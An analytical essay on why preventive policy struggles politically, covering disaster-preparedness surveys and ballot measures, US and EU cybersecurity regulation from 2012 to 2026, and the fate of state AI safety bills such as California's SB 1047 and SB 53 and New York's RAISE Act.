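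Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100m between preparing for disasters and providing relief. The median respondent gave 48% to preparedness. Bechtel and Mannino treated this as limited support because it was slightly less than half. Gilens and colleagues treat it as strong support because the government spends far more on relief than on preparedness. By Bechtel and Mannino's own count, federal spending on relief was about 30 times spending on preparedness between 1985 and 2010. Gilens and colleagues' interpretation therefore better answers whether the public wants more prevention than it gets.

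People who had lived through a disaster, or who lived in a county that had suffered one, were no more willing to pay for preparedness than others. Patient people gave it slightly more. Respondents who read that better preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100bn to $7bn gave preparedness about $5m more than those who didn't. This small response to such a dramatic claim suggests that lack of information about the benefits of preparedness isn't the main limit on approval.

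Price also had little effect on support. Respondents considered a dam that would prevent $20m of damage from a flood expected once every ten years. The dam would save $2m a year on average, so it would pay for itself in one year if it cost $2m and in seven if it cost $14m. Yet the lower price raised support by less than 5 points on a 100-point scale. People seem to approve of preventing floods without working out whether a particular project is good value.

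This fits the view of Gilens and colleagues that people support prevention mainly to avoid suffering and waste, whatever their own risk. *The Moral Foundations of Preparedness* (2024), another survey experiment, also finds more support for federal preparedness spending among people who put more weight on care and fairness.

### When prevention is on the ballot

Gilens and colleagues also looked for evidence that people vote as they say they would. They found 12 state ballot measures between 1990 and 2022 that dealt only with preparing for natural disasters. Legislatures had put 11 of these to voters at general elections, and nine of the 11 (82%) passed. Of all the measures that legislatures put to voters at general elections between 1990 and 2016, 75% passed.

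The difference means little, because the 82% is nine out of 11, and one more defeat would have lowered the rate to 73%. Legislatures also tend to choose proposals and timing that favour a yes vote. But voters approved large sums, including $800m for flood protection in Texas and $400m for dams and flood control in New Jersey.

Both studies cite California's Proposition 1E of 2006, which raised $4.1bn for flood defences, but they draw different conclusions from it. About 60% of likely voters with an opinion backed it in a poll two weeks before the election, and 64% voted for it. Gilens and colleagues conclude from the match that people mean what they tell pollsters. Healy and Malhotra stress that large-scale action came only after Katrina, although experts had warned about the levees before it. In New Orleans, 30% of residents in late 2006 named repairing the levees and pumps as one of their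 top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008 only 2% named flood protection as their top concern. The questions differ, but not by enough to explain such a large fall.

A ballot measure also removes the problem of credit, because voters decide based only on what the money is for and don't need to know which politician was responsible. Their approval is enough to pass the measure, but it may not help the governor who proposed it.

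### What legislators believe

Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), in *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, surveyed the public and state legislators. They told members of the public how much their state spent on disasters and how much damage it had suffered. According to Gilens and colleagues, respondents on average wanted about six times the current spending on both preparedness and relief. The legislators were open to spending more on preparedness but said they responded less to attentive voters on preparedness than on relief.

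The legislators also tend to think that the public cares more about relief than preparedness, according to *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a 2035 Initiative policy brief on the study. The brief advises them to use the overlooked support for preparedness to improve their chances of re-election.

That advice assumes that approval will turn into votes. Legislators may misjudge what their constituents favour but correctly expect no credit for providing it. As Olson's theory would predict, they hear more from families that have just lost their houses than from families whose houses a new levee may save one day, so they could underestimate support for prevention even if they listen carefully.

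Publicity can increase officials' support for prevention. Gilens and colleagues describe an experiment in which Mullin and Hansen told some local officials that a newspaper had covered an infrastructure failure that caused flooding. Those officials were more willing to support repairs that required a large tax increase.

### Distrust of politicians

*Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) presents a mathematical model in which publicity about prevention could hurt a politician, whereas it should help if the only problem is that voters don't know who protected them. The model's voters are fully rational and know that incumbents spend too little on prevention. They still re-elect those incumbents, and would punish one who spent more, because they cannot observe politicians' motives.

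An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose that 80 of 100 governors are honest and 20 want to reward their friends with public contracts. All 20 corrupt governors would start a large levee programme, and voters expect ten of the honest ones to do so too. A voter who sees a large programme should then put the chance that the governor is corrupt at two in three. A challenger picked at random has only a one-in-five chance of being corrupt, so the voter prefers the challenger. Governors who hold back are all honest, so voters re-elect them even though they build too few levees. If honest governors anticipate this and avoid large programmes, anyone who still starts one looks even more likely to be corrupt.

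The same distrust matters less for relief, because recipients can see that the money arrived, while people can't easily tell whether a levee was worth its price until there is a flood.

The survey evidence gives this account only weak support. Respondents in Gilens and colleagues' survey found the danger of corruption less persuasive than several other reasons for favouring relief. Bechtel and Mannino found no clear link between trust in politicians and support for preparedness. The governor experiment is harder to reconcile with the model, since higher spending made the governor more popular. But respondents were told that the governor had spent the money on prevention. Real voters can't be sure of that, and the model depends on that uncertainty.

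### Approval without credit

The surveys and the election results contradict each other less than they seem to. In the governor experiment, prevention raised the share of definite supporters by 9.9 points when everyone knew about it. If only one voter in a hundred knew, the same effect would add about 0.1 points. Healy and Malhotra's estimates are consistent with a gain of about that size. At the top of their 95% range, raising preparedness spending from $1 to $10 per person would have gained the president's party 0.12 points. The comparison is rough, because saying you would definitely vote for someone is different from voting for them. But it shows that voters could be quite willing to reward prevention and still produce the flat result Healy and Malhotra found, if few of them knew about it.

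Few voters are likely to know what politicians do to prevent disasters. News coverage of disasters concentrates on the immediate damage, and work on a levee seldom makes news. In *Experts and the politics of disaster prevention*, a blog post about the work of Gilens and colleagues, the statistician Andrew Gelman suggests that the field's lack of generally recognised experts also matters. Mendelberg replied that such experts exist. However, if the public doesn't know who they are, they can do little to tell voters which politicians have done well.

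A flood can give voters information about prevention that they otherwise lack. Gilens and colleagues cite a study by Arceneaux and Stein of a large American city that flooded badly shortly before a mayoral election. Most people surveyed had a view on whether government policy had left their neighbourhood better or worse prepared, and those views were linked to opposition to the incumbent. So voters may punish poor preparation after a disaster even if they don't reward good preparation before one. The threat of punishment gives politicians some reason to prepare, but a weak one if the disaster will probably come after they leave office.

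The flat result may also occur because voters know about a levee but care more about jobs or taxes. County election results cannot distinguish this low salience from ignorance. Politicians need publicity if voters don't know about the levee, but publicity will achieve little if voters know and care more about other things.

Short, who co-wrote the survey study, is more confident. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), he tells officials they are wrong to assume that voters won't reward them, or may punish them, for spending on prevention. He expects no backlash as long as the spending is not wasteful, both parties support it, and officials explain that it will prevent terrible losses. The evidence that voters won't punish officials is stronger than the evidence that they will reward them. His prediction also depends on favourable conditions,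 and support from both parties is hard to keep when one of them is allied with a well-funded opponent of the project.

### Public spending and rules for industry

All this evidence on approval and reward concerns public spending on natural disasters and disease, not preventive rules that an industry must pay for and has reason to fight. All taxpayers share the cost of a levee, and the construction companies that build it are likely to lobby for it.

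The test with counterarguments did not reproduce such a campaign. Respondents read the reasons for relief and for prevention side by side, at about the same length, and nobody was paying to persuade them. In a dispute over a safety rule, voters might see months of advertisements about lost jobs and higher prices and very little from the other side. The governor in the experiment had imposed a real cost by raising taxes, but had not angered an industry that could finance an opponent.

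The closest evidence on rules comes from votes in Congress. Gagliarducci, Paserman and Patacchini, in *Hurricanes, Climate Change Policies and Electoral Accountability*, found that members whose districts had been hit by a hurricane were more likely to support bills for stricter environmental regulation in the following year. The change lasted, and these members did worse at later elections. It occurred mainly among members with safe seats, who could lose votes with the least risk of defeat. The study covers a single, unusually partisan subject, and an industry campaign may not have caused the lost votes. But these members backed regulation after a disaster in their own districts, when public attention should have helped them most, and they still appear to have lost votes because of it.

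## Cybersecurity rules for essential services, 2012 to 2026

A company has to pay to protect its own computers, whereas taxpayers share the cost of a levee. A cybersecurity rule might require an electricity company to separate the computers that control its power stations from those its staff use for email. From 2012 to 2026 the United States tried several times to impose such rules on essential services and often failed, while the European Union (EU) passed two broad laws. Both face much the same danger, so comparing them helps to separate the effect of the risk from the effect of political institutions.

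### Who bears the cost of a breach

Cybersecurity fits the claim closely. Customers can't inspect a company's network, and few would understand it if they could. After an ordinary breach, the firm hires specialists and perhaps pays a ransom, and customers deal with stolen identities individually. Officials most fear a long failure of power, water or payments, which is rare.

In 2016 Sasha Romanosky of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, published a study of about 12,000 cyber incidents. Among the several hundred data breaches with a known cost, the mean was $5.9m, about 35 times the median of $170,000. A typical incident cost a firm only 0.4% of its yearly revenue. Romanosky concluded that most firms had little financial reason to spend much more on security, though his figures leave out most of what customers lost.

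The largest losses are far above that average. In 2024 hackers disabled Change Healthcare, which handles payments between American insurers and hospitals. Its owner put the cost at about $3bn, and many clinics went unpaid for weeks.

### The Cybersecurity Act of 2012

In February 2012 a group of senators led by Joe Lieberman, an independent, and Susan Collins, a Republican, introduced the Cybersecurity Act. It would have set mandatory standards for networks whose failure could cause mass casualties or catastrophic economic loss. Companies would have helped draft the standards, which would have set general goals and let each firm choose how to meet them.

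The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business federation, opposed the bill and sent Tom Ridge, the first head of the Department of Homeland Security, to testify. In *Securing America's Future*, Ridge (2012) said companies already had an overwhelming interest in protecting their systems. He expected the standards to start out flexible and become rigid, because Congress would be too busy to stop officials from adding detail. Companies would then move money and staff from fighting hackers to proving compliance. He also argued that if companies all adopted the same defences, a hacker who got into one would know how to get into the others. He opposed outside audits because he thought they would take up small firms' time and money and might expose confidential information.

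Other critics thought managers who met the minimum standard would see no reason to do more, according to *The Rockefeller Letter and the Cybersecurity Debate* (2012), an analysis by the law firm Cadwalader. The critics also thought the standards might be out of date before they took effect.

The worry about checklists is reasonable, because a company can pass an audit and still miss its worst weakness. The argument about identical defences is weaker for basic precautions. For example, knowing that every company has changed the default passwords on its equipment would not help hackers.

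In July, the sponsors made the standards voluntary and offered companies that adopted them partial protection from lawsuits after an attack. Lieberman explained in the Congressional Record's *Cybersecurity Act of 2012* (2012) that the mandatory version could not have won the 60 votes needed to end debate in the Senate.

The Chamber still objected because it thought the government could use voluntary standards to impose new obligations. This baffled the sponsors, because the Chamber had co-written a 2011 paper that recommended incentives for voluntary adoption (Senate Commerce Committee's *Rockefeller, Cosponsors Correct Chamber of Commerce Confusion on Cybersecurity*). But the Chamber's fear had some basis. Cadwalader noted that several agencies could already make such standards compulsory, and that the government could favour certified companies when awarding contracts.

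On 2 August 2012 the US Senate voted 52 to 46 for ending debate on the Cybersecurity Act, eight votes short of the 60 needed. Two weeks later a virus erased the data on 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company. That autumn, attackers disrupted the websites of at least nine large American banks over five weeks, and Leon Panetta, the defence secretary, warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor". When the Senate voted again on 14 November, the bill got 51 votes, one fewer than in August. The attacks were sudden and well publicised, but the worst damage was abroad, and the banks' customers mainly suffered inconvenience.

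Harry Reid, the Democratic leader in the Senate, blamed the Chamber, telling colleagues that no change to the bill would satisfy it (Federal News Network). Senator Jay Rockefeller, another sponsor, had already written to the chief executives of the 500 largest companies to find out whether the companies agreed with their lobbyists. About 300 replied. His staff concluded that many of them did not share the Chamber's hostility, according to Nextgov's *Business community open to cybersecurity legislation* (2013).

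However, Rockefeller had asked about the voluntary version, so the replies could not show support for mandatory standards. A critic quoted in E-Commerce Times' *Businesses Weigh In as Congress Reboots Cybersecurity Issue* counted 49 replies that dealt specifically with regulation and cooperation with government. At least 34 of them opposed Rockefeller's approach or accepted it only if the standards stayed voluntary. In extracts published by the Senate Commerce Committee, one energy company feared that "'voluntary' will lead to 'regulated'". Companies also knew their letters might become public, which gave them a reason to sound cooperative. The Chamber seems to have represented large companies fairly on mandatory rules but to have been more hostile to voluntary ones than many of them were.

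The five firms in the worked example offered to accept a weaker rule. In 2012 the bill's sponsors weakened it themselves, but its opponents still defeated it. President Obama then ordered officials to develop a voluntary framework, which they published in 2014. In 2015 Congress passed a law that protected companies from lawsuits when they shared information about threats, as the Chamber had wanted.

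### Pipelines after the Colonial attack

On 7 May 2021 Colonial Pipeline, which carried nearly half the fuel used on the US east coast, found that hackers had locked some of its office computers. The hackers had got in through an old remote-access account protected only by a password. The company shut its pipeline as a precaution, paid a ransom of about $4.4m and restarted after five days. By then thousands of petrol stations had run dry, largely because of panic buying.

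Three weeks after the attack, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) ordered the most important pipeline operators to report cyber incidents within 12 hours. In July it ordered them to adopt specific protections. The TSA could do this without a new law because Congress had given it power over pipeline security after the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001. Until 2021 the agency had used only voluntary guidelines, which one large oil and gas company had praised in its reply to Rockefeller. Before it was attacked, Colonial had postponed a voluntary TSA review of its defences, blaming the pandemic and an office move.

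The directives provide a partial test of the Chamber's predictions. Operators complained that the July directive set detailed requirements better suited to office computers than to pipeline controls, where a hasty software update can stop the flow. The complaint was valid, and in July 2022 the TSA rewrote the directive around goals and let each operator propose how to meet them. Ridge had expected flexible rules to become rigid, but this directive became more flexible within a year. The directives also expire unless the TSA renews them, and it did not propose permanent rules until November 2024.

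### A reporting law without a final rule

Congress responded to the Colonial attack with the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of March 2022, which requires companies to report a substantial incident within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) links the Act to that attack and to SolarWinds, a Russian operation that entered government networks through widely used software. Business groups had opposed a 24-hour limit for reporting incidents in an earlier Senate bill. Reports may help other companies protect themselves, but the Act does not require anyone to improve their defences.

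The reporting duties take effect only when the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issues a final rule. CISA published a draft in April 2024 and had 18 months by law to finish it. It missed that deadline and a later target of September 2026. The draft would cover about 316,000 organisations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). Companies objected that it covered too many firms, overlapped with other rules and would flood CISA with reports of minor incidents. Ridge had made the last point in 2012. CISA reopened the discussion in February 2026 and held online meetings with industry.

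CISA estimated the cost to industry at $1.4bn over 11 years, or about $400 a year for each organisation. Even if the true cost is several times higher, it is small for most of these firms, though a company that already reports to several regulators can fairly complain about duplication. The delay resembles the quiet politics of bank capital, since few voters know that the 2022 law still has no final rule. CISA sent the rule to the White House on 1 October 2026, and it was still under review on 11 November (MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026)). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) expects it to take effect in early 2027.

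### Water systems

The EPA tried to regulate the cybersecurity of water systems without asking Congress for new powers. States already inspected these systems every few years. In March 2023 the agency announced that existing regulations required these inspections to cover the security of the computers that run pumps and treatment equipment.

Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued the EPA, and two associations of water utilities joined them. They argued that the agency had exceeded its authority, because Congress had limited cybersecurity requirements to larger systems (Regulatory Oversight, *EPA Withdraws Cybersecurity Rule for Public Water Systems*, 2023). The associations, one of which was the AWWA, also complained that the agency had skipped the proper public consultation (AWWA, 2023). A court suspended the requirement in July, and in October the EPA told the states that it was withdrawing it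 (Fox, *Withdrawal of Cybersecurity Memorandum of March 3, 2023*, 2023). The agency still encouraged states to check cybersecurity voluntarily.

Local governments own most large American water systems, so the opponents were not a few rich firms protecting their profits. The systems' customers would have paid for the improvements. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, said the requirement would have significantly raised water prices in small towns (Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Bird Glad Biden Administration Withdraws Water Rule* (2023)). Her statement gave no figure, but a town with a few hundred customers has few people to share the cost of a security specialist.

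In November 2023, about six weeks after the withdrawal, hackers linked to Iran took over a controller at a water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. CISA found that attackers were breaking into this type of controller through its default password, "1111". Staff switched to manual operation and nobody lost water. An inspection might have caught the weakness at almost no cost, but inspections are years apart, so Aliquippa's might have come too late.

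### Liability for software makers

Companies that buy software depend on its makers to find and repair faults. If hackers exploit a fault, the customer usually bears the loss, because software licences exclude or limit the maker's liability. Even makers that could afford to pay damages therefore have less reason to test their products thoroughly, much like firms without the assets to pay.

In March 2023 President Biden's cybersecurity strategy proposed a law to make software companies liable for failing to take reasonable precautions, and to protect those that followed good practice. Officials were still working out the details when Biden left office in January 2025, and Congress never passed such a law. Part of the difficulty is technical, because nearly all complex software contains faults and a court would need a standard for which ones a careful maker should have found. Volunteers also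 write much of the code in commercial products.

Biden's weaker alternative was to use the government's power as a customer. In his last week in office, he signed an order requiring federal software suppliers to submit evidence that they had developed their products securely. President Trump removed that requirement in June 2025, calling such measures unproven and burdensome.

### A programme that industry wanted to keep

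The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards required sites with large stocks of dangerous chemicals to protect them against theft and attack, including cyberattacks. The programme grew out of fears after 11 September and lapsed in July 2023, although the House had voted 409 to 1 to renew it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) urged the Senate to renew it too. In 2012 Ridge had listed the programme among the regulations that already burdened business.

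By 2023, companies had good reasons to want the programme. They had already paid for fences, alarms and training, and the programme let them check workers against the government's terrorist database, which they could not do on their own. They also feared that without it, states would write conflicting rules. Chris Jahn, head of the American Chemistry Council, said he spent much of his time fighting federal regulation but that in this case "regulators and industry are aligned" (Chemistry World's *Six month gap in vetting people with access to high-risk chemicals*).

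One senator, Rand Paul, prevented the renewal by objecting, because the Senate can pass a bill quickly only if nobody objects. He argued that the programme duplicated others and favoured big companies that could afford compliance staff, according to Chemistry World's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards' expiry means rules will not be enforced*. The association of chemical distributors, many of them small, also wanted the programme renewed, though large firms do sometimes support rules that hurt smaller rivals. Paul also asked how sites had managed before the government got involved, and suggested that insurance had given companies a reason to be careful (ICIS's *Senator's opposition ends US chem plant security programme* (2023)). Insurance works less well for terrorist attacks because insurers have little experience on which to base a price.

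The Senate's leaders could have overcome Paul's objection by spending several days on the bill. They had not done so by November 2026, when CBRNE Central's *Chemical Plant Security Program Remains Lapsed Three Years After Single Senate Objection* reported that the programme was still suspended. A CISA official wrote in HS Today's *CFATS Expiration* that the agency had been making about 160 inspections a month and finding security gaps in more than a third of them. At that rate, it would have made about 6,400 more inspections by November 2026 and found gaps in over 2,000. The agency was defending its own programme, and the figures do not show how serious the gaps were. Organised opposition from industry cannot explain the lapse. The bill had nearly unanimous approval, but the issue was not salient enough for anyone to give it a few days of the Senate's time.

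### The European laws

The EU's NIS2 Directive replaced a narrower law from 2016. The European Commission proposed it in December 2020, and the European Parliament approved it in November 2022 by 577 votes to 6. The directive covers mainly medium-sized and large organisations in 18 sectors, including energy, water, health and banking. They must assess their risks, keep backups, control access to their systems and check their suppliers' security. They must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of discovering a significant incident and a fuller report within 72 hours. Senior managers must approve the precautions and can be personally liable for breaches of the rules. Maximum fines for the most important organisations are at least €10m or 2% of worldwide sales, whichever is higher.

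The Cyber Resilience Act covers digital products, from baby monitors to industrial software. The Commission proposed it in September 2022, and it became law in late 2024. Makers must design their products securely and supply security updates, normally for at least five years. Since September 2026 they have had to report faults that hackers are exploiting, and the other main duties apply from December 2027.

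Companies changed both laws but did not stop either. Negotiators dropped from NIS2 a duty to report serious threats that had not yet caused an incident. In 2023 large manufacturers, including Siemens and Ericsson, warned that the Cyber Resilience Act could disrupt supply chains. They wanted more time to comply and a shorter list of products subject to stricter checks. Negotiators shortened the list and extended the main deadline from two years to three. Organisations that maintain open-source software also won an exemption for non-commercial projects and lighter duties for themselves. These changes probably improved the law, because volunteers facing heavy legal duties might have stopped publishing widely used code.

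| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to protect essential services | Separate rules for some sectors, including electricity, banking and pipelines | NIS2 covers 18 sectors |
| Duty to report incidents | General law passed in 2022, final rule pending | Early warning within 24 hours, report within 72 |
| Duty to make software secure | No general federal duty | Cyber Resilience Act, mostly from December 2027 |
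| Compensation for faulty software | Contracts usually limit it | Individuals can claim for injury, damaged property or lost data if the product went on sale after 9 December 2026 |

The European laws have been weaker in practice than their text suggests. Each country had to write NIS2 into its own law by October 2024, and the Commission began proceedings against 23 of the 27 member states for failing to do so fully. Germany's law took effect in December 2025, more than a year late. In January 2026 the Commission proposed simplifying the rules for about 28,700 companies. It is too early to tell whether either law has reduced losses.

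### Institutions and the nature of the risk

The nature of the risk alone doesn't explain why the United States and the EU ended up with different rules. Breaches are as hard to understand in Europe as in the United States, and customers in both places bear their losses individually. Neither European law followed a single great disaster, and neither seems to have mattered much in an election.

The procedures for passing a law explain part of the difference. In 2012, 52 of 100 senators were ready to proceed with the American bill, which was not enough, and the House favoured a different approach. An EU law needs a majority in the Parliament and the support of at least 55% of the member governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. No single member can stop it, as Rand Paul did with the chemical programme. The Commission also has permanent staff who can work on a technical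 proposal for years, so a lack of public attention is less of an obstacle.

European companies also had a reason to accept common rules, because they might otherwise have faced up to 27 different sets of national rules. American chemical makers accepted a stronger federal law in 2016 for a similar reason. Interests may explain the Cyber Resilience Act better than procedures do. Many of the largest software makers are American, so European politicians risked less by regulating them. NIS2 is the fairer comparison because most of its costs fall on companies and public bodies in Europe.

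In the United States, much depended on whether an agency already had clear authority. The TSA had it for pipelines and acted within weeks, while the EPA's authority over water systems was doubtful and its requirement lasted seven months. Electricity companies have had mandatory cybersecurity standards for years under a law that Congress passed in 2005, two years after a blackout unrelated to hacking cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Both the TSA's powers and the electricity standards came from earlier disasters of a different kind, so a focusing event can make prevention easier long after the public has forgotten it.

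The harm from not having these rules is harder to estimate. No cyberattack on the United States has caused the destruction and loss of life that Panetta described in 2012. If the chance of such an attack had been 20% a year, the probability of 14 years without one would have been only 4%, so the most urgent warnings were probably exaggerated. But 14 years without one is consistent with a chance of 1% a year, as in the worked example, so the record does not settle whether the standards would have been worth their cost.

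## AI safety bills and the opposition to them, 2023 to 2026

Bills on advanced AI deal with what a company's own product might do or help someone do, such as make a biological weapon or attack a power grid, whereas cybersecurity rules protect a company's computers from outsiders. Most of these AI bills apply only to frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable AI models.

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, and in May 2023 its chief executive testified to Congress and warned of human extinction. The political mood then changed, as Kraus (2025) describes in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*. Both chambers of Congress explored AI legislation in 2023 and 2024, but in 2025 they considered banning most state AI laws without passing federal ones to replace them. The serious attempts to pass preventive rules therefore came from the states.

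### SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator in California, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations at a computing cost of over $100m. It would have imposed these duties:

- Before training a model, the developer had to secure it against theft, have a way to shut it down and publish a safety plan.
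- Before releasing the model, the developer had to test whether it could cause "critical harm". If the risk was unreasonable, the developer could not release it.
- Each year the developer had to hire an outside auditor. It also had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general.

Critical harm included mass casualties from a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties, or at least $500m of damage, from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from a model acting largely on its own. Harm did not count if it came from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

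If a violation caused harm or created an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or up to 30% for a later violation. If that computing power cost $100m, the penalty for a first violation could reach $10m. The attorney general could also seek damages.

The bill also addressed one form of the judgment-proof problem. A developer might place a model in a subsidiary with few assets, so that victims could win in court but collect little. The bill would have required courts to hold the related companies jointly liable if they had unreasonably structured themselves to avoid liability. That would not have helped if the damage exceeded the assets of the whole group.

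### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Legislators weakened SB 1047 before they passed it. An early version would have created a state body to oversee model development, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024). In July 2024 Anthropic, a frontier developer, asked legislators to drop this body and to rely more on penalties after harm and less on enforcement beforehand. Wiener accepted much of this in August. The change made the judgment-proof problem more important, because a company can't pay penalties that exceed its assets.

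Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. Their final report, in June 2025, recommended more transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. State Senator Scott Wiener drew on these recommendations for SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025.

The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025) sets out the new duties for large developers. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and publish a report before releasing a new model. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

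SB 53 does not ban the release of dangerous models, require a way to shut them down or require outside audits. An earlier draft required audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. Developers must keep their promises, but the law sets no minimum standard for what they promise. A company that makes a precise, cautious promise therefore risks a fine that it could have avoided by making a vague one.

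The fine is at most $1m per violation. A company must meet all the duties once its yearly revenue reaches $500m, and at that size it takes in $1m about every 18 hours. Bad publicity and protected whistleblowers probably deter companies more than the fine does.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. It was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53, because it would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1bn of damage. The technology industry lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul for a weaker law. She signed the bill in December after legislators agreed to rewrite it to resemble SB 53.

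| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Over 10²⁶ calculations and $100m in computing | Over 10²⁶ calculations, with full duties above $500m in revenue | Over 10²⁶ calculations and $100m in computing | Over 10²⁶ calculations and $500m in revenue |
| Ban on release at unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours | 72 hours |
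| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $1m | $10m, then $30m | $1m, then $3m |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a new office in the financial regulator |

Illinois moved in the other direction with SB 315, signed in July 2026, which requires annual audits from 2028. An auditor can check whether a developer has followed its own safety plan. Without an audit, officials depend mainly on what the developer or a whistleblower tells them.

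California and New York both dropped the ban on releasing dangerous models and sharply reduced penalties. Industry pressure was one cause, but California's experts had also recommended starting with transparency, so SB 53 cannot be treated simply as a concession to the companies.

### What the developers wanted

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. After obtaining many of the amendments it had requested, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who owns the developer xAI, supported the bill.

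Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. OpenAI had asked Newsom to let developers comply by following European or federal arrangements instead. An Anthropic co-founder said the version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed was too broad. Both companies welcomed the amended version and called for a federal law.

These positions followed the companies' interests fairly closely. SB 53's sponsors said its requirements were minimal compared with what large developers already did voluntarily. The law would therefore add little work for a developer that already published a safety framework, while rivals without one would have to publish one. Meta gave away many of its models, so it had more to fear from liability for modified copies.

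Federal filings show that OpenAI's lobbying spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76m in 2024, and Anthropic's from $280,000 to $720,000. Meta reported about $24m for 2024, slightly more than the $20m campaign in the worked example. These totals cover lobbying on all federal issues and exclude state lobbying, so they cannot show what any company spent on these bills. They also exclude super PACs, one of which had raised more than $100m by December 2025, according to Popular Information's *The AI industry's $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections*.

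### Start-ups and open models

Opponents argued that the California bills would hurt small companies. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, wrote that SB 53's paperwork would divert start-ups' money from their products. The thresholds in the final law address most of this objection. Few start-ups can afford to train a model with 10²⁶ calculations, and those that can need to publish only a more limited report if their revenue is below $500m.

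The objection was stronger for open models, which developers publish so that anyone can download and modify them. The final text of SB 1047 applied its shutdown requirement only to copies that the developer controlled, although some critics feared it would extend to copies on other people's computers. But the text also required developers to take reasonable care that modified copies did not pose an unreasonable risk, even if a user had removed the safeguards. Someone who modified a model became responsible for it only after spending more than $10m on computing, and removing safeguards can cost far less.

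A company such as Meta could not have controlled what users did to a model after publishing it, so it might have stopped publishing its largest models. The bill did not cover start-ups directly, but those that built products on these models would then have lost a free resource. SB 53 has no such duty, so this objection hardly applies to it.

### Rules on models or on uses

Critics also wanted lawmakers to regulate harmful uses of AI, not the models themselves. The same model might write poems in one office and screen job applicants in another, and only the second use calls for rules against discrimination. This approach makes sense for many everyday harms, because the employer or hospital using the model can check its results and be held responsible for them.

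Rules on permitted uses work badly for the worst cases, because someone who wants to make a biological weapon will not obey them. The developer is in a better position to prevent the harm, by testing the model and adding safeguards before release.

Newsom's objection in the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) was narrower. He thought a law aimed only at the most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. His objection later gained some support when the Chinese company DeepSeek trained the model behind its successful R1 system with roughly a thirtieth of SB 1047's threshold of 10²⁶ calculations. The bill would have let a state agency change that threshold each year from 2027, but not the $100m minimum cost, so the agency could not have extended the law to cheap models.

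However, SB 53 uses the same computing threshold as SB 1047 and adds a revenue threshold for its main duties. If SB 1047 would have given the public false confidence, SB 53, which Newsom signed, could do so too.

### Competition with China

Opponents also argue that safety rules would slow American companies and let Chinese ones overtake them. Vice President JD Vance told a Paris summit in February 2025 that restricting AI would paralyse a highly promising technology. Kraus thinks rivalry with China helped turn governments away from safety, along with industry pressure, the Trump administration's influence and evidence that AI was useful and profitable.

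This argument is stronger against rules that cause longer delays. Suppose American developers are six months ahead. A rule that delays each model by a week would use up about 4% of that lead, while a one-year pause would put them six months behind. Publishing a safety framework takes little time. SB 1047's ban could have caused a long delay, but only for a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The bill also required developers to protect models against theft by well-resourced attackers, which might have helped the United States keep its lead.

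By early 2025, China already required AI developers to register their models with the government, while the United States had no such requirement.

Governments can make the same argument on behalf of a single company. France proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. About 18 months later, in late 2023, it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for them. In the meantime, a French start-up, Mistral, had raised €105m. Cédric O, a Mistral co-founder and former French digital minister, warned that the cost of complying could put the company out of business. The EU adopted rules for these models anyway, and Mistral survived.

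### The demand for evidence

In 2024 Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress from California urged Newsom to veto SB 1047, writing that little scientific evidence showed advanced models could cause mass casualties. Newsom likewise wrote that regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science".

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that industries have often demanded proof in order to delay regulation. They quote three statements without saying who made them, and the three are hard to tell apart: a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about smoking, a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and the Lofgren letter.

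The comparison shows that people can misuse a demand for evidence, but not that Lofgren was wrong. Someone with good reasons for doubt would use much the same words as someone hired to spread it. The cases also come from industries whose critics turned out to be right, whereas critics of Alar and of the Year 2000 bug probably overstated the danger. By 1965 researchers had extensive data linking smoking to lung cancer, while nobody in 2024 had comparable data on AI catastrophes.

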